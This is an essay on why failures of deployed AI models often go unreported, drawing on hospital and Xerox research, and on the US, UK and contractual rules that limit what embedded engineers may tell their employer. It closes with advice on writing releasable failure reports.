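People may notice a failure without reporting it. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 166 were problems that disrupted a nurse's work, such as missing medicine or broken equipment, and 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or unnecessarily.

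For 93 per cent of the problems, the nurses did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and took no further action. One ran out of clean linen at night and took some from another unit, which may have left that unit short. To count a problem in the remaining 7 per cent, the researchers required only that a nurse bring it to the attention of a manager or the department responsible.

Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had chosen eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for good nursing, and many of the nurses stayed late without pay to finish their work. But the nurses had little spare time and took pride in coping alone. Of those interviewed, 70 per cent believed that their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions themselves. The researchers concluded that managers who hear of no failures are probably not present or receptive enough.

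Later research in hospitals supports this. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 healthcare providers at a Canadian hospital and found that practitioners who could resolve a safety problem on the spot generally preferred to forget it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Do healthcare workers report safety issues after fixing the problem* lists the usual reasons for not reporting: the problem had harmed nobody, seemed to be a one-off, or seemed inevitable. An analyst who spots the missing "not" in time could easily give any of these reasons.

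Danish figures suggest that where an established reporting system exists, staff will use it for events with no obvious harm. Lean Blog's *What If Every Hospital Learned From Every Other Hospital’s Safety Incidents?* (2026) breaks down 127,850 safety events that people in Denmark reported individually in 2024. About 64 per cent had either no consequence for the patient or an unknown one. The figures do not show how many other failures went unreported, and that number could be large.

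In an AI deployment, the nurses' closest counterparts are the model's users. An analyst has a report to finish, and correcting a bad translation by hand is quicker than explaining it to someone. Engineers differ because repairing the system is part of their job and they often find faults interesting. But Tucker and Edmondson include repair technicians among the workers who face similar conditions to nurses, and engineers can be just as proud of coping alone. Applying the 93 per cent figure to either group would be a mistake, but a failure usually reaches the record only if the user tells the engineer and the engineer then reports it, so even moderate reluctance in both could hide most failures.

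### What Xerox's repair technicians knew

A closer parallel to embedded engineers is the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers, who also worked for the vendor and spent their days in customers' offices. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, studied them in the 1980s and published his findings as *Talking About Machines* in 1996. Geiger's review *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008) highlights Orr's view that the technicians' job was to maintain "a triangular relationship" between technicians, customers and machines.

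The customer was often the best source of information about a fault, so copier technicians taught customers what to look for and how to describe it. They also looked for evidence themselves. Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* describes a technician who began a visit by examining the spoiled copies in the bin and deduced that the fault was not the one the customer had reported. An engineer with access to an AI system's logs can similarly look for answers that users discarded, questions they asked repeatedly and drafts they rewrote completely, without waiting for a complaint.

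The technicians told each other "war stories" about difficult faults, often over meals. In one, an improved circuit board made the copier shut down when a certain part short-circuited, but the instructions for the error code it displayed didn't mention that part. Two technicians spent four hours on the problem before the machine happened to display a more useful code. Their story saved colleagues the same four hours, and it shows that a failure can mislead people even when the machine reports it.

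Little of this knowledge reached the company. Managers believed that good service meant following the manual, so one technician kept his own sheet of tips and hid it from the quality inspectors. Another had suggested a more efficient way to install a machine. He heard nothing for six months, then saw his idea in a company bulletin under the name of the person who had taken his call, and he never submitted another suggestion.

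Xerox's researchers later built Eureka, a database where technicians could share solutions. In an early French trial, they compared 40 technicians who used it with 40 similar ones who did not. After two months, the users' parts costs and service times were both about 10 per cent lower. The technicians turned down payment for tips, which they thought would encourage quantity over quality, and asked to have their names attached instead. Within a year of Eureka's launch across France, about a fifth of the technicians there had contributed. People who repair things will evidently write down what they know if their colleagues use it and they get the credit.

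Even then, technicians mostly shared the knowledge with each other. Brand cites the system's developers, who wrote that there was no formal process for adding Eureka's contents to the manuals. There were exceptions, such as a Canadian tip described in KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*. The tip led technicians in Brazil to replace a 90-cent connector instead of a $40,000 copier. Someone also passed it to manufacturing, where the company could correct the fault at its source.

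Orr's findings apply fairly well to what engineers want to share, and with whom. Like the technicians, they are likely to tell a colleague about a clever repair before they fill in a form for headquarters. The technicians could discuss any copier with any colleague, but the need-to-know rule often prevents cleared engineers on separate projects from comparing failures at all. Secrecy therefore weakens conversation between colleagues, the channel that worked best at Xerox, and leaves the developer more dependent on formal reports, which worked worst.

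Half of the faults the technicians dealt with came from misuse, and they had a saying: "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer." An AI engineer can likewise teach users to phrase their requests to avoid a bad answer. This satisfies the users, but the developer may never learn that the model needs changing.

### Reasons to patch and reasons to report

If a developer judges its engineers by customer satisfaction and contract renewals, they will often have good reason to patch a fault without reporting it. An engineer can add a line to the model's standing instructions in an afternoon, and the customer sees the problem disappear. A formal report takes time, draws attention to the fault and may not lead to a better model for months. It may also embarrass the customer's manager, whose support the engineer needs to stay on site.

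Ganesh's advice shows how good service can have this effect without anyone wishing to hide anything. He recommends that when a fix takes less than a day, the engineer should build and deliver it without another round of coordination with product managers. He tells of a shipping company that asked for a dashboard with 14 metrics, which his team expected to take three months to build. The company actually needed to know when trucks were late, and the team solved that problem in four hours. This was better for the customer than a long project, but if engineers treat a model's mistakes the same way, headquarters will hear only about the ones they couldn't fix quickly.

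On the other hand, an engineer who has to look after a system has good reason to want a proper repair. Ganesh learned this from a script he wrote as a temporary way to delete old data. Twelve months later it had spread to multiple deployments at a customer with almost 100,000 people, and his team supported it for years. He now wants engineers to ask, before they deliver a fix, who will respond when it breaks and whether it belongs in the main product. He would also judge them by what they add to the product, which would give them a reason to tell headquarters about problems that other customers may share.

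Ganesh's account is one person's recollection, from a talk promoting this way of working, but the incentive he describes is plausible. It is strongest for failures that come back to the engineer, such as a script that breaks at night and wakes somebody up, and weaker for a wrong translation that nobody notices. An engineer who is about to move to another customer also has less to fear from a patch that fails next year. And while Ganesh's team could build a file viewer overnight, an embedded engineer usually can't retrain the model. Depending on a working product therefore gives engineers a fairly strong reason to report frequent, disruptive failures but very little reason to search for rare, quiet ones.

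A developer could correct for some of this by crediting engineers for confirmed failure reports separately from renewals, and by naming them on the resulting fixes, as Xerox did with tips. It would also have to avoid treating a site with many reports as badly run, because that would make an engineer who checks carefully look worse than one who doesn't check at all.

### A usable site record

An engineer who waits until the end of the month to write a report will have forgotten much of what a specialist needs. It is better to make a short record the same day and keep it inside the customer's protected environment, at least until the vendor and customer agree on what may leave and in what form. The example below is a record of an invented case of the missing "not".

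| Field | Example entry | What is hard to tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate messages into English so that analysts can summarise them | Whether the model failed at something it normally does well or was unsuited to the job |
| Model version | Model name, installation date and current standing instructions | Whether an update caused the fault or a newer version already fixes it |
| Input type | Short, informal messages transcribed from speech by software | Which other inputs are likely to cause the same failure |
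| Expected result | "Do not move the trucks", confirmed by a human translator | Whether the model was wrong or the user disliked a correct answer |
| Actual result | "Move the trucks", with no sign of uncertainty | What kind of mistake the model made |
| Consequence | The analyst corrected it before anyone acted | How urgently the developer should respond |
| Frequency | 3 of 200 messages checked in one week | Whether this was a rare slip or a pattern |
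| Workaround | A translator now checks every message that contains an order | Whether later silence means that the fault has gone or that people are avoiding it |

Some of these fields are easy to fill in badly. In the task field, people may use the same word for different things. Ganesh warns that when a customer says an "agent" keeps failing, the engineer should first find out what the customer means by "agent", which could be a single prompt, a sequence of steps or something else. A developer that guesses wrong may spend weeks testing the wrong component.

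The input type needs more detail than seems necessary at the time. An entry that said only "circuit board" would not have helped the designers whose camera failed on yellow boards. In the translation example, software had transcribed the messages from speech, and that detail could be decisive. The transcription may have lost the "not" before the text reached the model, in which case retraining the model would not fix the error.

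Recording only the model version may also mislead, because the model's surroundings can change while the model stays the same. In one of von Hippel and Tyre's cases, a machine that inspected solder paste suddenly became unreliable some months after installation. Engineers working on another part of the process had made the circuit boards' plastic coating slightly thinner, so the machine's laser was reflecting off the metal underneath. An AI engineer should therefore note recent changes to document formats, databases or connected software.

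An error count means little without the number of cases checked. Three errors in 200 messages suggest a rate of about 1.5 per cent, but "three errors this week" could come from an excellent model or a terrible one. If nobody has counted, "unknown" is a better entry for frequency than "rare".

Under "workaround", the engineer should include attempts that failed. Xerox's technicians disliked "shotgunning", their word for swapping in new parts until a fault went away, because they learned nothing about the cause. Rerunning a prompt until the answer looks right has much the same problem. If the engineer records that the error persisted after two rewordings and disappeared when the user shortened the message, a specialist has a clue to the cause.

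Even a complete form will leave out some of the context of a failure. In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Cox (2007) compared Orr's account of the technicians' stories with Eureka's entries, which had set fields for problem, cause and solution. Cox found that the entries covered technical faults but left out the local setting and the dealings with customers, which were important in the stories. A few lines of free text would preserve some of this context, for instance that the analyst was working through a backlog at the end of a night shift.

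The engineer should also use those lines to say how the failure was found. If a planned check found it, the developer can estimate how many similar failures that check would have missed. If an analyst happened to know the sender and thought the message sounded odd, there are probably other failures that nobody has noticed.

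## Establishing what staff may tell their employer

An engineer who has made a good record of the missing "not" will want to show it to a specialist at headquarters who understands why the model drops negatives. They work for the same company and may hold the same clearance, but that gives them no general right to share a customer's information. The engineer may be free to send the specialist one customer's entire record right away, while even telling the specialist that another customer's project exists could be a crime.

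### The conditions for hearing a US government secret

Companies that work with US government secrets must follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), 32 CFR Part 117. The July 2026 text defines an "authorized person" as someone who is eligible for access, has signed an approved nondisclosure agreement and has a need-to-know. The specialist must meet all three conditions before the engineer may describe anything classified to them, in writing or in conversation.

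"Clearance" usually means eligibility, so a specialist with only a Secret clearance can't hear the Top Secret parts of a failure. The nondisclosure agreement is normally Standard Form 312. *NISPOM in 2026*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, says a company must report an employee who refuses to sign it. The agreement is between the employee and the government, so the employer can't release the engineer from it, even to hear about a failure.

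Need-to-know is usually the hardest condition to meet. The person who holds the information decides whether a colleague needs it, so an engineer can often decide without asking an official, unless the customer has imposed stricter rules. But the colleague's need must come from work "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". *Safeguarding classified information*, the section on disclosure in Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies the same test when a company shares classified information with its own cleared employees.

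Much therefore depends on what the customer hired the developer to do. If the contract requires the developer to keep a translation tool working, a specialist who has to find the fault probably qualifies. If the contract only requires the developer to deliver a finished model, a specialist who wants to improve the next commercial release probably does not.

Many cases will fall between these two. A developer could reasonably argue that nobody can support a model without learning how it fails. The agency could reply that most of the benefit would go to other customers. The two sides could avoid this argument by naming failure diagnosis as a task in the contract. The redacted section on testing and refinement in OpenAI's contract may do something like this.

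### Which details are secret

Only officials with written authority can classify information for the first time, so the engineer does not make the original decision about whether the missing "not" is secret. Contractors do derivative classification, which means marking a new document as classified because it repeats or reveals already classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations requires people who do this to train at least once every two years.

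Paraphrasing a classified message does not remove its classification. If the original message was "Do not move the trucks", the engineer could write that the model reversed an order about vehicles, but this note would still be classified if the order's existence was secret. Leaving the notebook on site and describing the message from memory would not help either, because the rules define information as any knowledge that a person can communicate.

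The engineer can consult a security classification guide to find out which details are classified. An authorised official issues the guide, which lists the elements of a subject that must be classified, at what level and for how long. A guide might make the content of intercepted messages Top Secret but leave unclassified the fact that the agency uses software to translate them.

The agency applies this guidance to a particular contract through a contract security classification specification, for which the Defense Department uses DD Form 254. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security classification requirements and guidance*, an agency must include this specification or an equivalent when a contract requires access to classified information. The Department of Defense (2014), in its instructions for the form, calls it the "principal authorized means" of giving a contractor this guidance.

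According to the text of the rule on FindLaw, the specification also identifies the officials responsible for interpreting it and covers any permission to disclose information about the contract. An embedded engineer would do well to read it before the first failure. Many classification guides probably predate language models and have no entry for a model's error rate or its tendency to drop negatives. The engineer cannot fill that gap, because classification guidance is exclusively the agency's responsibility, and should treat the detail as secret until one of those officials answers.

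A collection of failure reports can be more sensitive than any one of them. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that needs protection. For example, forty reports that a model mistranslates a dialect, each with a date and an office, could show which region the agency started watching and when, even if each report is harmless alone.

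### Why a cleared colleague may still be out of reach

A specialist who meets all three conditions may work in a building where nobody can lawfully keep the report. A cleared company needs separate approval to store classified material. Staff must not discuss classified information over an unsecured telephone, and the company needs written authorisation from the contracting agency to send Top Secret material outside its own location. The simplest legal way to consult the specialist may therefore be to fly them to the site.

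The engineer and the specialist may also work for legally separate companies. OpenAI set up a separate deployment company in 2026, and other developers may do the same. If the developer owns most of that company's voting shares, the rule on parents and subsidiaries requires both companies to hold clearances at the level of the information, and sharing must still be essential to the contract. An engineer at the subsidiary who shows a classified prompt to a researcher at an uncleared parent makes an unauthorised disclosure.

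A developer also cannot freely warn its other government customers. Under Part 117, a contractor may not pass classified information from one agency's contract to another federal agency unless the agency that controls the information authorises it. Suppose an engineer at an intelligence agency finds that a model reverses orders in transcribed speech, and the Army uses the same model. The developer may know that the Army is at risk but still need permission to explain how it found out.

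These restrictions apply even if the engineer sees the secrets only on government premises. The Code of Federal Regulations makes contractors responsible for protecting classified information at government sites as well as at their own. The developer therefore has its own reason to discourage careless reports, since it could lose its clearance over an employee's well-meant phone call.

Special access programmes use extra controls to limit particularly sensitive information to even fewer people. ClearanceJobs' *Requirements for Special Access Programs* explains that the government publicly acknowledges some of these programmes but keeps the existence and purpose of others secret. A programme can also have compartments, so even a person inside it may know only part of the work.

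Joining a special access programme takes more than the right clearance. ClearanceJobs' *An Elite Club* (2013) describes a separate briefing and nondisclosure agreement, and sometimes a polygraph. The rules have changed since then, most recently with the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), which replaced the general procedures of 2015. Other departments can impose their own rules through their contracts, as the Code of Federal Regulations allows. A specialist with a Top Secret clearance who has not joined the programme still counts as an outsider. If the programme's existence is secret, an engineer inside it may not even be able to explain to the specialist why the conversation has to stop.

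AI makes these boundaries harder to manage because one assistant can search the documents of many offices. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) includes an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the software company Unstructured, of an Iraq analyst who has no legitimate reason to read covert reports on Chinese military technology. Suppliers try to prevent such access by giving each group a separate library for the model to search.

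Suppose a fault lets the Iraq analyst's assistant retrieve one of the Chinese reports. The engineer who investigates has now seen something they were not authorized to see. A full account would reveal Chinese secrets to the Iraq team's specialist, and Iraqi secrets to whoever maintains the Chinese library. The engineer should call a security officer before anyone at headquarters. A leak between projects is probably one of the failures a developer would most want to hear about, but it is also one of the hardest to describe lawfully.

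Delay can make matters worse because, according to German, secure systems often erase questions and answers when a session ends. By the time the engineer finds a specialist who is allowed to hear the details, the engineer's memory could be the only record of what the model wrote.

### Secrecy that hides a mistake

An agency may find a failure embarrassing, especially if someone acted on the wrong translation, but US rules have long prohibited classifying information for that reason. The White House's Executive Order 12356 (1982) banned classification "to conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment. Section 1.7 of the current order, the White House's *EO 13526* (2009), keeps the ban, and the July 2026 text of Part 117 still relies on that order.

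The ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment helps an embedded engineer less than it appears to. It depends on why an official classified the information, which is hard to prove, and most reports of embarrassing failures also contain details that are properly secret. If the model mistranslates an intercepted message, for example, the message is still secret even if the error embarrasses the agency. An agency can also keep a failure quiet without classifying it, by no longer showing the engineer the logs.

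The ban also doesn't let the engineer declare a document unclassified and send it to their employer. *Classified National Security Information* (2022), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out how someone who lawfully holds information can challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong. The agency should give a first written response within 60 days, and if it has not answered after 120 days, the challenger can take the matter to an interagency panel. The engineer must keep protecting the information in the meantime, and the developer could train the same fault into its next model before the challenge is resolved.

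Other parts of the order should make improper classification less common. Officials who make the initial decision to classify information must be trained at least once a year, including on how to avoid overclassification, and the order provides for sanctions. But an official who leaves an embarrassing report classified is much less likely to get into trouble than one who releases a real secret.

Outsiders can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act lets an agency withhold secrets only if they are "in fact properly classified", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Exemption 1*. A journalist can ask a court to apply this test, although judges usually defer considerably to agencies on national security. The developer could eventually learn about a failure through a successful lawsuit, but this would be a very slow way to get a bug report.

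### Unclassified work for the government

The engineer has much more freedom when the work is unclassified, though some of the information may still be controlled unclassified information. This is information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. A draft budget or a list of weaknesses in a computer network might qualify.

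The definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from the government or was created or held on the government's behalf. For example, if the developer had already found the missing "not" in its own tests, its test results would not become controlled just because an agency later had the same problem.

People don't need a clearance to receive controlled information, but they should need the information for a lawful government purpose, and some markings restrict access further. "NOFORN", for example, excludes people who are not US citizens. The specialist must also receive the information on a suitable system. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) suspended the next phase of a scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. But it kept the underlying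 security requirements for protected defence information, so an engineer still shouldn't paste a controlled document into an ordinary company chat.

Defence contracts often also include clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), *Disclosure of Information* (2016). The clause bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information about the contract "to anyone outside the Contractor's organization" without the contracting officer's written approval. It exempts information that is already public and work that the contracting officer has designated as fundamental research.

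Clause 252.204-7000 does not restrict release inside the contractor's own organisation. If an engineer saw a model put the wrong figure in an agency's budget summary, the clause would not stop the engineer from telling a colleague at headquarters, although the rules on controlled information might limit how much of the document the colleague could see. A developer that reads the clause as a general ban on internal reports gives up information it could lawfully have.

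However, the clause does not define "organization", so it is unclear whether a separate deployment company and its parent count as a single organization. A developer that uses such a company should ask the contracting officer to settle this in writing.

The clause is a bigger obstacle when the embedded engineer works for a consultancy. If Accenture holds the contract and its engineer sees Gemini fail, Google is outside the contractor's organisation, so Accenture would have to identify the specific information it wanted to release and ask permission at least 10 business days in advance. If Google holds the main contract and Accenture is the subcontractor, a literal reading would require Accenture to submit its request through Google, so Google would learn about the failure from a request for permission to tell it. The parties could avoid this by agreeing that failure reports may pass between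 them.

The clause's wording has not changed since October 2016, but the instructions for using it have. The department has rewritten most of its procurement rules since late 2025. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that the department first issued temporary replacements, in force from 1 February 2026, and planned formal rulemaking afterwards. Under the July 2026 replacement, officials are instructed to use the clause when a contractor will handle or generate unclassified information that may be too sensitive to release publicly. The wording could still change in the formal rules, so an engineer should read the clause in the contract itself.

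Prototype agreements, such as those the department signed with AI developers in 2025, are generally outside the ordinary procurement rules, so the clause doesn't apply to them automatically. The parties can still include it, as the defence company Textron Systems does in *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, which replaces "contract" with "agreement" but keeps the limit on release outside the contractor's organisation.

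### Colleagues who are foreign nationals

The specialist who best understands the failure may be a foreign national, as many AI researchers in the United States are. Export controls can prevent the engineer from describing the failure to that specialist, even if nothing is classified and both work in the same US office. Under US law, giving controlled technical data to a foreign person inside the country can count as an export.

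The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data about military equipment. Suppose a model helps mechanics repair a missile and gives the wrong torque for a bolt. The correct figure may be controlled technical data, in which case the engineer could not give it to a French researcher on a work visa without a licence or an exemption. The engineer could probably say that the model confuses two units of measurement, because this describes the model and reveals nothing about the missile.

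For these purposes, "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents and certain refugees. A researcher with a green card can therefore receive the torque figure but would not normally qualify for a security clearance. The government can grant a non-citizen limited access to Confidential or Secret information, but not Top Secret, when their regular duties require it. Some categories of information have stricter rules. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) reserves classified US cryptographic information for citizens with a final eligibility decision and a need-to-know.

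The Export Administration Regulations separately cover technology with both civilian and military uses, such as some chip-making equipment. Whether the engineer needs a licence under them depends on the technology and the researcher's country. A developer can't easily solve either problem with one list of approved staff, because the same person may be allowed to read about some customers' failures but not others.

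Someone trained in export law could separate the customer's technical data from the description of the model's behaviour. This would be safer and more useful than excluding every foreign national from failure reports, as a cautious manager may do. A blanket exclusion is simple, but it could remove some of the people most able to fix the model, and US law can treat it as illegal discrimination.

### Banks, hospitals and other private customers

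Private customers rely mostly on contracts. A nondisclosure agreement between the customer and the developer usually lets the developer's staff use confidential information to provide the service, so the engineer can consult a specialist who is repairing that customer's system. The agreement may stop a research team from using the same information to improve a model for everyone. For example, if a model confused the two companies in a planned merger, the engineer could tell the research team that it mixes up similar names, but probably couldn't name the company that the customer plans to buy.

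Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A chemical company might lose a batch because the model it uses to plan production misread the curing temperature. If that temperature is a trade secret, the engineer should share it only with people the customer has approved. The protection normally lasts as long as the information remains secret, so it can outlast a nondisclosure agreement.

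Health information needs more care because the hospital cannot agree to share everything. Under the US health privacy law, HIPAA, a developer that handles patient records for a hospital normally signs a "business associate" agreement, which limits how its staff may use the records. Suppose the model leaves a penicillin allergy out of a discharge summary. To make the record anonymous by the usual method, the engineer must remove the patient's name and full admission date, although the year may stay. If the agreement doesn't let the developer use patient records to study model failures, the engineer can't send the full date to the research team, even if it would help them find the model update that caused the error.

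Confidential supervisory information includes examination reports and the ratings that examiners give a bank. The Federal Reserve's rules let a bank share this information with a technology supplier under a written contract, but the supplier may use it only to provide the contracted service. The bank cannot waive this restriction, because the information belongs to its regulator. Suppose a bank uses a model to summarise an examiner's report, and the summary leaves out a serious weakness in the bank's lending. A research team working on the general model could not read the missing finding.

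Legal privilege lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. Sharing them with outsiders can destroy this protection, though courts may make an exception for people the lawyer needs in order to give advice. If a model reverses a lawyer's view that a client will probably lose a case, the engineer can report that the model reversed a conclusion. Sending the lawyer's words to headquarters could help the other side argue that the client has given up the privilege. The engineer should ask the client's lawyers first, since losing the privilege would hurt the client far more than a wrong summary.

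Private customers can usually give permission more easily than government agencies, except where a regulator or a patient has the final say. A developer could ask for this permission when negotiating the contract, before a failure has made the customer nervous.

### The same question in Britain

The UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 is concerned mainly with the subject of the information and the effects of disclosing it, so a "SECRET" marking does not decide whether someone has committed an offence. The Act covers employees of government contractors as well as civil servants. For subjects such as defence, the prosecution generally has to show that a contractor's disclosure was damaging. Under a stricter rule, members of the intelligence services and others officially notified that it covers them can commit an offence by disclosing information about intelligence work, even without proof of damage.

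The Act allows a contractor's employee to disclose information for the purposes of the contracted work if this doesn't break an official restriction. An embedded engineer can therefore sometimes consult a specialist at headquarters about a fault they are both working on. The difference from the United States may be small in practice, because British agencies also apply need-to-know and can impose written restrictions on their contractors.

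The 1989 Act has no public-interest defence, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former intelligence officer. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts but left the 1989 Act in place. An engineer who tells headquarters about a dangerous failure without lawful authority therefore can't argue in defence that the disclosure served the public interest.

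### Reporting wrongdoing to someone else

An engineer who is not allowed to tell the developer about a failure may still be allowed to tell an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct within an agency. Some reports to Congress are also lawful. The law prohibits retaliation against people who make these reports, which are called protected disclosures. Standard Form 312 preserves these rights.

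The law protects most employees of defence contractors when they report problems such as gross mismanagement of a contract, a violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A report that the model once left out a "not" would not normally be protected. It might be if managers knew that the model regularly reversed the meaning of orders and kept using it to direct convoys through minefields.

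The same law protects reports to certain people within the contractor, such as a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. This protection from retaliation does not give engineers a new right to disclose classified information, so a manager who receives it must still be eligible for access to it and have a need-to-know. Engineers who overlook this limit may wrongly conclude that they can tell headquarters everything.

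Contractors at intelligence agencies have a separate system, which lets them take an "urgent concern", such as a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, to an inspector general. They can also take it to the congressional intelligence committees if they follow directions on how to contact them securely. Emailing a classified prompt to a member of Congress would not be a protected disclosure, and could end the engineer's career.

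State law offers these engineers limited help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents. That may exclude an engineer whose job is to help a customer. A state also cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets.

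The rules protecting private customers' secrets also have exceptions. Federal trade secret law protects a person who confidentially tells a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. HIPAA allows staff of a business associate to disclose patient information to a suitable health authority if they believe in good faith that a hospital's conduct is unlawful or endangers patients.

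None of these routes is a good substitute for telling the developer. An inspector general can investigate an agency that ignores dangerous translations, but cannot retrain the model and may have no reason to inform the developer, which can. An engineer who makes a protected disclosure could ask the inspector general to recommend that the agency authorise a technical report to the developer.

### Who may hear which details

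The table applies when the engineer and the headquarters colleagues work for the same legal entity and the contract adds no stricter terms. "Research team" means staff who improve the general model and do not work on the customer's system.

| Failure detail | Permitted recipients | Who needs further permission |
|---|---|---|
| The model drops negatives in transcribed speech, and the agency has confirmed that this fact is unclassified and uncontrolled | Any colleague at headquarters, including the research team | Other companies and the public, if the contract restricts release |
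| The text of a classified intercepted message | Eligible colleagues who have signed the agreement and need the text for the contract, in an approved place | Everyone else at the developer, and other agencies |
| The name of a secret special access programme in which the model failed | People whom the programme has admitted and who need to know | Everyone else, including colleagues with Top Secret clearances |
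| A wrong figure in a controlled but unclassified budget | Colleagues who need it for the government's work, on a suitable system | The research team, unless the contract includes its work, and other companies |
| The correct torque for a missile bolt, if unclassified but export-controlled | US citizens, permanent residents and others whom export law treats as US persons, if they need it for the contract | Other foreign nationals, who need a licence or an exemption |
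| The name of a merger target that the model confused with another company | Colleagues working on that customer's system | The research team |
| A secret curing temperature that the model misread | Colleagues whom the customer has agreed to include | The research team, and the customer's competitors |
| The admission date of a patient whose allergy the model omitted | Colleagues whose use of it the business associate agreement allows | The research team, unless the agreement covers its work |
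| A bank examiner's finding that the model left out | Colleagues who need it to provide the contracted service | The research team, even if the bank is willing |
| A lawyer's advice that the model reversed | People whom the client's lawyers have approved | All other colleagues |
| Classified evidence that managers knowingly ignored a dangerous failure | An inspector general, or the appropriate congressional committee through a secure and lawful route | Colleagues at headquarters who do not meet the usual conditions for access |

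## Writing a failure report that can leave the site

Even when the rules allow an engineer to tell headquarters about a failure, the full record usually has to stay in the customer's protected environment. The engineer needs a releasable report, meaning one that an authorised reviewer has cleared to leave that environment. It should include enough detail about the model for the developer to find the fault, without revealing the customer's work.

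In an invented case, an intelligence agency uses a model to summarise reports from its officers. The summaries of short reports are accurate, but when a report exceeds about 20,000 words, the model sometimes drops the word "not". In one summary, "the group will not use the northern port" becomes "the group will use the northern port". An analyst catches the error and tells the embedded engineer, who records it the same day.

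### From the full record to a releasable version

The engineer starts by separating what the model did from what the agency was doing. The model dropped a negative while summarising a long document. The group, the port, the source and the office that wanted the summary are details of the mission. If a hospital or a law firm could have had the same failure, the engineer can describe it in their terms. Some details concern both the failure and the mission. The developer needs to know the document's length, for example, but an exact length might identify a particular series of reports, so "over 20,000 words" is safer than "20,412 words".

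Before going further, the engineer should ask the responsible official whether the behaviour itself is classified. If it is, rewording the report will not make it releasable.

The engineer then replaces the sensitive input with a substitute. Changing the names in the original is risky, because the order of events or an unusual quantity may still identify it. A better substitute is a long public text, such as a harbour authority's annual report, with added sentences that contain negatives in known places. The engineer runs this text on the customer's system first. If the "not" disappears again, the substitute has probably preserved whatever causes the failure.

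The engineer then tries to reproduce the failure on an unclassified copy, the same model version running where the developer's ordinary staff can use it. A file created on a classified network generally needs a review before it can leave, even if it covers a harmless subject such as harbours. A developer can avoid much of this review by writing a stock of test documents in advance and sending them in. Copies are then already available outside, so only the results need to come out.

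An authorised reviewer then checks the report, ideally alongside the full record, because a reviewer who sees only the clean version can't tell what it might give away. The engineer should not approve their own report. Similarly, when Department of Defense staff want to publish, a superior has to sign the request form, and the reviewing office rejects forms signed by the author.

After approval, the report moves by an approved route. Sending a file from a classified network to a less protected one is called a cross-domain transfer. A person or a filter typically checks the file for hidden content, such as comments or earlier drafts, so plain text is easier to send than a formatted document. The engineer should find out early which file formats and storage media the site accepts. The Pentagon's publication reviewers, for instance, accept email, paper and CDs but not flash drives.

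The full record stays at the site under a reference number that also appears on the releasable version, so the engineer can look up the original if the developer has questions. The number should be random, because consecutive numbers would show how many failures the site had recorded.

### The invented report, before and after

| Field | Full record, kept inside | Releasable report |
|---|---|---|
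| Task | Summarise reports on one smuggling group for a named office | Summarise long reports in English |
| Model | Exact version, platform and standing instructions | Exact version only |
| Input | A 26,000-word report from a secret source | A public harbour report with 100 added negatives, cut to several lengths |
| Expected result | "The group will not use the northern port" | "The crew will not repaint the north pier" |
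| Actual result | The summary says the group will use the port | The summary says the crew will repaint the pier |
| Frequency | 6 of the 50 long reports that the office received in March | Negatives reversed: none of 100 at 15,000 or 19,000 words, 12 of 100 at 21,000, 11 of 100 at 30,000 |
| Consequence | An analyst nearly sent a patrol to the wrong port | The error could have misled a decision |

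The most useful entry for the developer is the frequency. The errors jump somewhere between 19,000 and 21,000 words and then stay level, which suggests that the surrounding software starts doing something different at that length. If the model were simply losing track of long documents, it would probably get worse gradually. The software might split longer documents into parts, summarise each part and then summarise the summaries, so the model could drop a "not" at either stage. A specialist can test this on the unclassified copy by running the harbour report with and without splitting. If splitting is the cause, a change of settings may fix the problem without retraining the model.

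The developer can't tell whether 12 per cent is close to the true rate for intelligence reports. Each paragraph in those reports normally has a short bracketed mark before it showing how secret it is. Perhaps the marks make the model less accurate, or make the document longer than its word count suggests. The engineer could test this by adding meaningless bracketed letters to the harbour report, since real secrecy marks would alarm everyone who handled it afterwards. The standing instructions are missing too, and a line telling the model to "leave out qualifications" might account for many of the failures. If the engineer mentions that such a line exists, the developer could ask for the test to be repeated without it.

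### When the failure disappears with the secret

Other failures disappear when the engineer makes the substitution. Suppose, in a second invented case, that the model learned in training from public websites that a certain factory was closed. When it summarizes a secret report that the factory has reopened, it writes that the factory is closed. When the engineer replaces the factory with an imaginary one, the summary is correct, because the model learned nothing in training about a place that doesn't exist.

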